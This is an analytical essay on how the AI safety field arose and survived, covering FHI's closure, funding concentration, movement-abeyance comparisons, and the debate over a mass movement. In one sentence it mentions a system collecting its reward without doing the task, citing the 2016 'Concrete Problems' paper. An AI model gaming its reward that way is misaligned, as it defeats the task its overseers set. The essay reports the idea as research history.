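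### Helping to start the companies they feared

The early groups are also partly responsible for the growth in AI itself. In *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) told the story of the leading AI companies for *The New York Times*. According to the summary at the top of the ABS News Service version, the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it".

DeepMind fits the charge fairly well. Hagey reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of its founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, who invested when few others would have considered it. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few people agreed with him. By late 2012 he had given up on investing more because the company had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.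 A year or two can matter a lot to a startup, and without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later or failed.

Musk and Altman, who had both praised *Superintelligence*, then helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling Yudkowsky, who by then wanted governments to shut such projects down, but his claim fits the history. Open Philanthropy hoped to make OpenAI safer through a $30 million grant that gave Karnofsky a seat on the company's board. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first big round of investment. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025)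 notes that Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic too.

A defender of the early groups can reply that neural networks would have advanced without them. Hinton's 2012 result came from the University of Toronto, and by the end of 2013 Google and Facebook were both hiring the field's leading researchers. The defender can add that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better for some of the people building it to have read Bostrom. DeepMind and OpenAI employed safety researchers early on, and researchers at the two companies wrote the 2017 paper that made human feedback practical for deep learning. Leike, Legg and Amodei were among its six authors. But the same method also made chatbots much more useful, which helped sell them. Amodei's worry in 2011 that trying to prevent a disaster might cause it was reasonable.

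### Ideas, people and timing

The early groups could have caused the later field by supplying its ideas, by supplying its people, or by making it start sooner. The evidence is strongest for the ideas. Wiener and Good had warned about intelligent machines decades before, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky turned the warnings into a detailed argument, and Roytburg and Miller still trace AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They also credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, with turning those concerns into five technical problems, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the task. Amodei and Steinhardt, who helped write the paper, had joined Karnofsky in questioning MIRI's strategy in 2013. They had rejected much of MIRI's approach, but they were working on a version of the same problem.

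The early groups supplied relatively few of the field's people. Most of the thousands of authors Roytburg and Miller counted have no known connection to those groups, and many were still in school in 2014. But some of the people the groups did supply were very influential. Dewey and Beckstead went from FHI to Open Philanthropy, where they helped decide which researchers got money, and Tallinn helped found or fund several of the main organizations.

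The effect on timing is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The field's first large grants came in 2015. Without the early groups, the field would very likely have started by 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI a political issue and Hinton was giving interviews about the danger. So the field could have started at most about eight years earlier because of the groups. If Russell and Musk would have acted anyway, the difference was probably two or three years. If the groups also brought DeepMind and OpenAI forward by a year or two, safety researchers gained less time than that before the systems they were worried about arrived.

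## What groups that faded or closed show about survival

FHI lasted through the years when almost nobody cared about its subject, then closed in April 2024, when governments were holding summits on AI safety and the institute had more money than it could spend. An explanation of how the early groups survived should account for this closure. It also has to be checked against groups that failed, because most of the evidence so far comes from groups that lasted.

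### Why survivors mislead

Suppose people start 100 small political groups, 80 of them with a devoted founder, and ten of the groups last for twenty years. Suppose also that a founder's devotion makes no difference to whether a group lasts. On average, 80 percent of the surviving groups will have had a devoted founder, and so will 80 percent of the groups that closed. A sociologist who studies only the survivors may well conclude, wrongly, that devotion helps groups last.

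A trait can look helpful even when it lowers a group's chance of survival. Suppose 80 groups have a devoted founder and 20 do not. If one in ten of the first set survives and one in five of the second, there will be eight survivors with such a founder and four without. Two-thirds of the survivors will then share a trait that halved their chances. Statisticians call this mistake survivorship bias, and avoiding it requires looking at the groups that closed as well.

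Research on abeyance is especially prone to survivorship bias because sociologists usually apply the word after a movement has revived. The best-known cases, including the National Woman's Party, are therefore mostly ones followed by a revival. In their study of the single-payer campaign in the social movement journal Interface (2016), White and Finnegan admit that abeyance and demobilization are both "best explained in hindsight". The history of AI risk has the same problem. People write about MIRI because it lasted, while a mailing list that closed in 2002 would have left very little behind. Nobody seems to have counted the groups concerned with AI risk, so the share that survived is unknown.

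### The Foresight Institute after nanotechnology

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the Foresight Institute to promote nanotechnology, by which Drexler meant molecular machines that could build objects with atomic precision. Many of the first members came from the L5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts, and wanted something smaller and more focused. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor paid for two related organizations in 1991, and in 1993 the institute began awarding a nanotechnology research prize named after the physicist Richard Feynman.

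Nanotechnology then became a large field without adopting Drexler's goal. The United States government started a national program in 2000, but most of the money went to new materials and very small devices. In 2003 Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued in a published exchange of letters that nobody could build the machines Drexler had in mind. Drexler defended them. A year later the journalist Ed Regis described him in *Wired* as a marginal figure in the field he had helped create. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, wanted nanoscientists to keep their distance from Drexler and the futurists around the institute because of what he called the "giggle factor".

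The institute first responded by committing itself further to nanotechnology. It renamed itself the Foresight Nanotech Institute in May 2005, but went back to its old name four years later. It has kept its prizes, conferences and interest in technologies that might transform human life, and now works on AI, longevity, neurotechnology and space as well as nanotechnology. It also offers one-year fellowships to researchers and has a program on "existential hope", a term from a 2015 paper that Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt published through FHI.

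Drexler's original cause has survived less well than the institute. Foresight still offers $250,000 to the first people to build both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale device for adding numbers, but that is now a small part of what it does. Drexler went on to work at FHI and later worked on AI governance. In Taylor's terms, the institute preserved a network and an identity much better than a goal. It stayed open by changing its focus, so its age is a poor guide to how well its original cause has fared.

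### How FHI closed

FHI, by contrast, closed while its cause was flourishing. It had grown quickly after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the second gift was, according to Sandberg, the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, up from four in its early years. It had outgrown the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers.

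The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still needed the faculty's permission to hire people or raise money. In 2020 the faculty froze both, with occasional negotiated exceptions. FHI's contracts lasted only two or three years, so the freeze would empty the institute without anyone dismissing its staff. Almost any contract that began before the freeze would have run out by the end of 2023.

By June 2022 the headcount was back to its 2017 level, and much of the £13.3 million was never spent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. Oxford closed FHI on April 16.

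The university has said little about why it closed FHI. In a public statement, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him it did not have the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute.

The former staff Ough interviewed all believed the freezes were meant to throttle their work. They told many stories about the bureaucracy. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Jan Kulveit, who ran a COVID-19 forecasting project there, was offered money to extend it worldwide, but he wanted to hire outside software engineers and the university found the grant too difficult to accept.

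Some evidence for the university's side comes from FHI's own people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offenses were petty ones, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email, traveling without risk assessments, and forgetting to cancel a visitor's SIM card, which left the faculty paying the bill. Staff also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, and this was poorly received. Sandberg attributes the unspent money partly to the faculty's limited capacity for hiring, which is close to what the university told Bostrom.

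Both accounts are probably partly true. A small faculty could have been overwhelmed by an institute larger than itself and also disliked it. But nearly all the detail comes from people who wanted FHI to continue. Chris Timpson, the faculty's chair from 2018, declined to comment, and Ough was writing for *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest funder.

Bostrom's way of running the institute made matters worse. He worked late into the night and disliked interruptions. Tanya Singh, who spent five years in senior operations jobs there and was sometimes his assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times. Cotton-Barratt's 2021 resignation letter criticized Bostrom for neglecting relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there, and Bostrom thinks this set FHI back by about a year.

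Then, in January 2023, Bostrom's racist 1996 email to the Extropians became public. The university suspended him while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues, who wanted to know what would happen to FHI. The university would discuss that only with the director. In August it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

Oxford told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The email could not have started the decline, because the freeze began more than two years before it came out. But the affair damaged FHI's reputation and left it without a working director for about seven months, when it badly needed someone to negotiate for it.

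### Depending on a host

Funding could not keep FHI open because the money had to go through the faculty. The Singularity Institute had far less money in 2009, when it discovered a theft, but its board could hire anyone it could afford.

The best evidence that this dependence mattered comes from FHI's own Governance of AI Program, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up in 2017 and which grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 the team left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which kept growing while FHI lost staff. The two groups had shared an office, a culture and much of their subject, but the comparison is imperfect because the team had a different leader and its policy work was easier to explain to outsiders.

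FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford. They also discussed joining one of its colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or appointing a chief executive so that Bostrom could concentrate on research. None of this happened, partly because they did not want to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

A group can survive within a host institution, though. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on large questions about the future, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

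That difference had mattered less when FHI was partly funded by academic grants. Donor funding later freed its researchers from writing for other academics, but this also weakened one of the faculty's reasons for wanting them around. FHI's informality also worked better with four people than with forty, and Sandberg concedes that its managers "somewhat failed" to give it more structure as it grew. Some habits that suited FHI during the years of little attention caused problems once it was successful.

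### Three movements that came back

Sociologists have also studied groups that nearly disappeared and then revived. *Movement Professionalization* (Holland, 2004) follows one in Knoxville, Tennessee, from 1982 to 1999. It began as Solutions to Indigent Care in Knoxville, which opposed a $4 million cut in health care for the poor, and later took up other causes. Holland joined in 1996 and served on the board. She recorded interviews with 42 members and read the group's minutes, newsletters and press coverage.

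The group first declined in the late 1980s, after its first paid organizer resigned. Its budget fell from more than $50,000 to less than $9,000, and a few volunteers ran it for almost a year without paid staff. In 1991 it hired a director who knew how to apply for grants, and it began a campaign on care for pregnant women. Members surveyed 57 local obstetricians and gynecologists and found only two who were taking new patients and would accept Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The budget recovered to more than $43,000.

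The group declined again in 1995, when that campaign ended and the director left. Her successor cut the mailing list from 800 names to 80, because most people on it had been inactive for years. By 1997 the group had 200 members and had started a campaign on welfare.

Holland and her colleague Sherry Cable had argued in 2002, according to Kaftan, that this group's ability to mobilize depended on its internal organization rather than on outside political conditions. Both declines began when a key employee left, which supports their argument. The revivals are harder to interpret, because each new director came with a new issue. The director hired in 1991 told Holland that prenatal care was such a powerful issue that anybody dynamic could have made it work. The welfare campaign responded to an outside event, a law that Congress had passed in 1996. The study also has survivorship bias, because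 many former members declined to be interviewed.

White and Finnegan's study of activists for single-payer health care had a similar problem, since they found activists by asking other activists. Even so, 25 of their 36 interviewees said the Affordable Care Act had diverted energy from the movement or deflated it. One organizer, a nurse, recalled that meetings were very well attended before the law passed and then dwindled. Fifteen interviewees thought the law made their work harder, 14 saw it as an opportunity, and seven thought it was both.

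White and Finnegan found that many of the activists were still hopeful. With no way forward in Congress, 26 of the 36 were working mainly on single-payer plans for individual states. Their optimism looked more justified by the time the study came out in 2016, when Bernie Sanders was campaigning for the presidency on the same idea. The activists had kept a detailed policy ready for him, but public attention returned because of his campaign.

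The women's movement in Franco's Spain had to survive for much longer, and under a dictatorship. Threlfall writes in *The Women's Movement in Spain* that the regime denied people nearly every right to meet or form associations, so the movement that emerged in its last years had to begin in secret. *Social movements in abeyance in non-democracies* found that activists from before the dictatorship could still pass on their aims, methods and sense of identity to later activists, mainly through cultural activities.

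Cultural activities presumably looked less threatening to the police than a political organization, and they gave the authorities no single group to close. LessWrong's readers had a much easier time, but they too stayed in touch when their main meeting place emptied. The 17 interviews from Spain cannot show how much was lost, since women whose links to the earlier movement had broken would have had little to report.

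### Comparing the cases

The Turkish Women's Union, which dissolved in 1935, is a second example of a group that closed. Kaftan gives two explanations. In one, Turkey's leaders were displeased because the union had hosted an international congress that issued a declaration against Nazism while the government was trying to stay neutral. In the other, the members voted to dissolve the union because women had won the vote and it had achieved its purpose. The first explanation points to the union's dependence on the state, and the second to a goal too narrow to sustain the union once it was achieved.

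The table compares the cases on five possible causes of survival. Many entries are judgments, and "unclear" means there is too little evidence to judge.

| Case | Outcome | Several donors | Independent of a host or government | Steady recruits | Flexible goal | Low running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI) | Survived | From 2006 | Yes | From 2009 | Yes | Yes |
| Foresight Institute | Survived | Unclear | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
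| Knoxville group | Revived twice | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single-payer campaign | Revived | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Spanish women's movement | Revived | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| FHI | Closed in 2024 | Yes, but one dominated | No | Until 2020 | Yes | No |
| Turkish Women's Union | Closed in 1935 | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | Unclear |

Independence comes closest to separating the survivors from the rest. Both organizations that closed depended on a more powerful body, while all the surviving organizations could make their own decisions. Spain is the exception, probably because the movement there consisted of people and their habits, which the regime could not abolish by decree even though it could harass the members.

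The other causes explain less about which groups survived. FHI closed even though it probably had more money than any of the other groups ever had, and its goal was as flexible as anyone's. The single-payer campaign came back while keeping to one policy. The Knoxville group survived two periods when hardly anyone was joining. Its low costs helped, because volunteers can keep a group going on $9,000 a year. But high costs explain little about FHI's closure, because it did not close for lack of money.

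This is weak evidence. Without Spain, there are six cases, two of which closed. If independence had nothing to do with survival and two of the six happened to lack it, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that those two were the ones that closed. If five such traits were tried and they were unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one would fit the outcomes perfectly would be about 29 percent. Leaving out Spain also makes the pattern look neater than it is, and all seven cases are ones that somebody thought worth writing about.

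## What would happen if public attention faded again

In 2010 a few dozen people worked on AI risk, and the Singularity Institute spent $644,669. In 2026 donors expect to give almost 2,900 times that much to AI safety. If the public lost interest now, the field would have far more money and people than it had in 2010, but most of those people have never worked in a poor and unpopular field.

### The field in late 2026

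The best recent headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, lists 70 organizations that do technical research and 45 that work on policy, governance or advocacy. It estimates that they had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff had been growing by 21 percent a year, and at that rate the whole field would have reached about 1,300 by September 2026. Commenters pointed out that McAleese had missed Chinese institutes and many academics who work on safety without using the label, so the true number is probably higher.

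About 110 of the people on his lists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 135 at government bodies in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Safety jobs at the big AI companies can pay millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the funder has to compete with those companies for staff.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people looking for grants, compares 13 funders. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to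 one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Rich donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests in companies |
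| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | More than a dozen donors in several countries |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Seven others | About $32 million | About $138 million | Various |

The total is about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 is higher here than in its own post because Manifund includes a second fund that covers other catastrophic risks.

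Wealth from AI companies is a growing part of this funding. The OpenAI Foundation went from nothing to second place in one year. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026), and its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Coefficient Giving is planning for many new donors, though it says nobody knows how much they will give or when.

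Most Americans support AI guardrails, but far fewer say AI is among the issues that matter most to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 91 percent of American adults considered AI guardrails important and 86 percent backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But when AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults in October which issues mattered most to their vote, 35 percent included AI, compared with 85 percent for the economy and 64 percent for the war with Iran.

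Few Americans name AI when they have to think of an issue themselves. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July what they most wanted candidates to talk about, fewer than 4 percent said AI. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, about 1 percent of Americans named computers or technology in the fall. Members of Congress probably know this, since only 6 percent of senior congressional staffers in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues.

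Much of the public attention to AI is about data centers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed an AI data center in their community, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes an Ohio Senate candidate's ad that called his opponent the "face of data centers". Someone who objects to a data center because of electricity prices may not care about losing control of AI. If public attention to AI risk in the narrow sense faded, it would therefore fall from a fairly low level.

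### Why attention usually falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described the usual course of public interest as an "issue-attention cycle." At first, a problem worries experts but not the public. Then some event alarms people, and they are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. After a while they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some get discouraged, some find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually replacing it in the news, and the old one gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

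Downs thought public attention was most likely to fade when a problem hurts only a minority, when a majority or a powerful group benefits from what causes it, and when it isn't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI risk meets the first two conditions. Most people have not suffered from a loss of control over AI, and many enjoy the products or own shares in the companies. The third condition fits less well, because each new generation of AI systems gives reporters something to write about.

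He also noticed that the agencies, programs and laws people create at the height of interest usually survive its decline. His main example was the environment. The United States set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and it still exists after several rises and falls in public concern. If AI follows the same pattern, what lasts will depend a good deal on what governments have set up by the time interest peaks.

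### What the FTX collapse tested

AI safety has already had one large funding shock. In February 2022 the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. AI was one of its main funding areas. Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, had argued with Karnofsky as a student about whether tiny reductions in extinction risk were worth paying for. By September the fund had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

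On November 10, 2022, Beckstead and the rest of the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. People who had left jobs or hired staff because they had been promised grants had to find the money elsewhere. Some grantees also had to return money they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of effective altruism's main organizations, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX that year.

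Some projects ended when the Future Fund closed, including a competition that offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change the fund's staff's minds about AI. Open Philanthropy ran a replacement in 2023 with $225,000 in total prizes. It also invited stranded grantees to apply for help, but it raised its standards for new grants because many more people were competing for its money. Its own donors had also become poorer, because shares in Facebook's parent company lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022.

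Yet the field almost tripled over the next three years, by McAleese's count. If donors explained the field's persistence, the slump should have lasted longer. It didn't, partly because a second very rich donor already existed and partly because of luck. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, and AI risk got more attention in the following months than ever before. The FTX collapse therefore shows that the field could survive losing a major donor while interest was rising, but it has not yet lost money and attention at the same time.

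### If attention falls while AI keeps advancing

Most of the large donors formed their views on AI before voters had heard of the problem, so there is little reason to expect them to stop giving if voters lose interest. Tallinn began giving to the Singularity Institute around 2010, and Open Philanthropy made its first grants in the field in 2015. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, a reason that would get stronger if AI kept improving.

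The institute and donor explanations therefore both predict that research organizations would survive almost intact. Belief would be easier to sustain than in 2005, when people had to take the prospect of superintelligence largely on trust. The forums would continue too, since LessWrong attracted over a thousand survey respondents when the press hardly covered the subject.

Work that depends on politicians and the public would suffer first. Advocacy groups would find it harder to recruit, and legislators would have less reason to vote for rules that companies oppose. Companies might also shrink their safety teams if customers and regulators stopped asking about safety, although they would still need systems that do what users want. Government institutes would probably continue with smaller budgets, as Downs would expect.

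If public attention faded again, the field would survive but might have little influence. It could produce excellent research on dangerous systems while the companies building those systems ignored it.

### If an AI market crash takes the money too

A crash is more dangerous because many of the field's donors would lose money at the same time. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, who funds Schmidt Sciences, all invested in Anthropic's first big round in 2021. So did Macroscopic, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. These five funders account for about $1.43 billion, or 77 percent, of the giving Manifund expects in 2026. Most of these people also made fortunes elsewhere, and some may have sold their shares or given them away, but technology stocks tend to fall together.

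If those five funders cut their giving by 70 percent and all the others cut theirs by 30 percent, the field would still get about $720 million, more than the $566 million on Manifund's list for 2025. Funding would have to fall much further to return to anything like its 2010 level.

Going back to last year's budget would do more harm than it might seem, because Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its strongest grantees to plan bigger budgets, buy more computing power and pay higher salaries. An organization that tripled its staff in 2026 would have rent, contracts and cloud bills sized for that staff, and would have to dismiss people quickly. By contrast, the Singularity Institute, which started in July 2000 just after the dot-com bubble burst, got through the following years because it cost almost nothing to run.

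If the donor explanation is right, the field would shrink sharply, and the groups with savings or several funders would last. If the institute explanation is right, the outcome would depend on whether a few experienced people at each organization kept their jobs. A crash could even help, because companies would stop offering researchers millions of dollars and the surviving nonprofits could hire people they cannot afford now.

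The effect on beliefs would depend on why the market crashed. If AI systems had stopped improving, many people would conclude that the danger was distant or imaginary, and critics would remind them of every early forecast. If companies had only borrowed too much, their systems would still exist and others would buy them cheaply. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, observes in a footnote to the 2025 letter that expecting fast progress to continue is the kind of thinking that can drive bubbles.

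### If governments turn hostile

Governments have so far mostly dropped AI policies rather than attacked AI safety groups. In *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Transformer reported in late 2025 that President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI and that the EU was set to weaken and delay its AI Act. A hostile government could go much further by investigating donors, withdrawing charities' tax exemptions, refusing visas or ordering its own institutes to work on something else.

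Institutes that depend on a government or another host would close first, as FHI did at Oxford even though it had far more money than it could spend. These include the government bodies where McAleese counts about 135 people. In 2025 the United States kept its AI Safety Institute open but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "Safety," the word that described its original job.

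Having donors in several countries would make the field harder for any one government to suppress. Macroscopic is Swiss, Astralis has British and Swedish branches, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million from Berlin. But Coefficient Giving, which expects to provide more than half of the money, is American. If the American government were hostile, foreign donors could keep some research going abroad but could replace only a fraction of the rest.

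Informal ties are the hardest thing for a government to break. Women in Franco's Spain passed on feminist ideas through cultural activities when they could not organize, and a web forum can move to a server in another country. The beliefs would probably survive too, and hostility can unite people in a way that indifference does not. Of the three cases, this one would look most like the abeyance Taylor described, because a larger movement would lose its access to power and fall back on its most committed members. The movement might not stay quiet for long, however, because a public fight with the government would attract attention.

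### Whether well-paid recruits would stay

The American sociologist Nancy Whittier studied whether activists change after their movement declines. In *Feminist Generations* (1995) and a 1997 article on political generations, she followed the radical women's movement in Columbus, Ohio, from 1969 into the 1990s. She found that "micro-cohorts", groups of women who joined within a year or two of one another, came to share an idea of what being a feminist meant. They kept that idea for decades, including through the 1980s, when feminism was out of favor. The movement changed mainly because newcomers with different experiences replaced people who left.

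If AI safety works in the same way, a person's first years in the field matter a lot. People who joined in 2005 learned that the subject was unpopular and that they would be lucky to be paid to work on it, while those who join in 2026 learn that it is a profession with fellowships, application rounds and a job market. MATS, a research training program, began as some students' side project, with five fellows in its first cohort. According to the 2025 letter, it now takes around 100 people at a time, accepts 4 to 7 percent of applicants and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

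Pay has changed just as much. Manifund reports that the organization that runs Tallinn's grant rounds is advertising engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. Yudkowsky, the best-paid person at the Singularity Institute in 2011, earned about $80,000 that year. Even after adjusting for inflation, the new jobs pay at least twice as much.

Whittier's findings suggest that the recent recruits would still care about AI risk if the money ran out, but would also still think of it as a job. Most would presumably return to ordinary software or research work. The activists she studied also had to earn a living, and many looked for jobs outside the movement that suited their politics. People who leave in this way can still donate, advise and come back when there are jobs again, though a researcher who spends five years on something else will have a lot to catch up on.

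Money is clearly not the only attraction now, since many people at nonprofits could earn several times as much at an AI company and have chosen not to. But they still earn a comfortable salary, and giving that up to work for nothing would be much harder. The recruits are also largely untested, because about 50 of the 115 entries on McAleese's lists are organizations founded in 2023 or later, after the FTX collapse.

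Whittier's evidence may be too encouraging as well, because she interviewed women who had been central to the movement, and casual members were probably less loyal to it. But even if 95 percent of today's staff of about 1,300 left and did nothing more about AI, the remaining 65 people would still outnumber those who worked on the problem in 2010, and they would have much better research to build on.

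### The dispute over a mass movement

People in AI safety disagree about whether to use the current public attention to build a broad popular movement. For years most of them preferred what Transformer calls the "inside game" of working in companies, advising officials and writing for experts. That has begun to change. Activists have held hunger strikes outside AI companies' offices, and groups such as PauseAI organize protests. Even Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI have written a book for the public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The crowds are still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 rally in San Francisco.

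Advocates of a broad base point out that AI companies have more money and better access than their critics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports the industry, claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that whoever has organized voters will shape it. On this view, people worried about extinction need allies who worry about jobs, surveillance and their children. They can't insist on their own priorities, because the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to a 2025 poll by the group Seismic.

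Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on AI for the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that climate groups benefited from using many different tactics in pursuit of one agreed goal. Her example of a useful radical group was Insulate Britain, which annoyed drivers by blocking major roads. The group declared its protests a failure, but they made home insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Transformer's writer saw little cohesion among the screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and researchers who are now worried about AI. Rogers was unsure whether such different groups could agree on a single goal, but thought they might if they met regularly to look for one.

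Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argued in September 2025 against building a popular movement for AI safety. Members of a movement commit to specific demands and feel betrayed when leaders change them, but the right policy on AI keeps changing with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would already have been asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI fell last year. Leicht therefore expects related but more popular causes, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement.

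He also thinks that organizers could damage the support AI safety already has. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and he credits this partly to opposition that politicians believed was genuine. They would take such opposition less seriously if they could trace it to rich donors. People would also blame the experts for the movement's worst behavior. Research on the radical flank effect suggests that extreme groups can help moderates, but Leicht argues that this works only when people can tell the two apart, which would be difficult if the same donors paid for both.

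In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. The case looks like the association Leicht had warned about, but Transformer's writer drew the opposite lesson, that angry people need a political organization to join. One attack can't show which view is right, but it has probably made donors more careful. The managers of Tallinn's grant rounds say they do not want to recommend money for work likely to inflame public discussion of AI.

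Leicht would prefer a variety of narrow groups that speak for their own members, such as unions on jobs and artists on copyright. He cites Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

A mass movement would lose most of its members when attention fell. The National Woman's Party went from about 60,000 members to 200 active ones. If a movement of 100,000 people shrank by the same proportion, about 330 unpaid members would remain, equal to a quarter of the field's present staff. The present expert network might retain fewer people but more technical knowledge, and it could change its positions more easily.

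Narrow groups have a different advantage, because they exist for other reasons and can survive when AI is out of the news. In Bloomington, a university office and a women's shelter kept an annual feminist march going in years when no movement organization could. A union could likewise keep working on rules for AI in the workplace. But it would drop extinction risk long before it stopped bargaining over wages, so relying on such groups would probably preserve some AI policy but very little concern about losing control of AI.

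If Downs is right about what outlasts public interest, the movement's size at its peak matters less than whether it secures a law or an agency. Broad pressure seems more likely than expert advice to achieve this against the industry's opposition, as the Senate vote suggests. Leicht worries that the result would be a bad law, which can last as long as a good one. A broad coalition may achieve the most lasting results by campaigning for a few simple measures that will still make sense after the technology changes, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection, alongside expert groups that do not depend on the coalition. Leicht doubts that such measures can rally anyone, and the small size of the protests so far is some evidence for his view.

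### Signs that the field could last

The simplest sign of how an organization would fare is how long it could pay its staff with no new income. At the end of 2009, the Singularity Institute had enough savings for about three months. Anyone can calculate this for today's nonprofits from their tax filings, but these appear a year or more late and do not yet show the growth of 2026.

Promised money should count for less than money already received, as FTX's grantees learned. Coefficient Giving has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of that sum. If the rest arrives in yearly installments, Epoch has cash for roughly one of the three years it has planned for.

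To estimate donor concentration, economists square each funder's share of the total and add up the results. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would make the field just as concentrated. By Manifund's figures, AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 funders in 2025 and will have about 3.0 in 2026. But if the five funders with ties to AI companies would all cut back together in a crash, they should count as one, which lowers the 2026 figure to 1.6.

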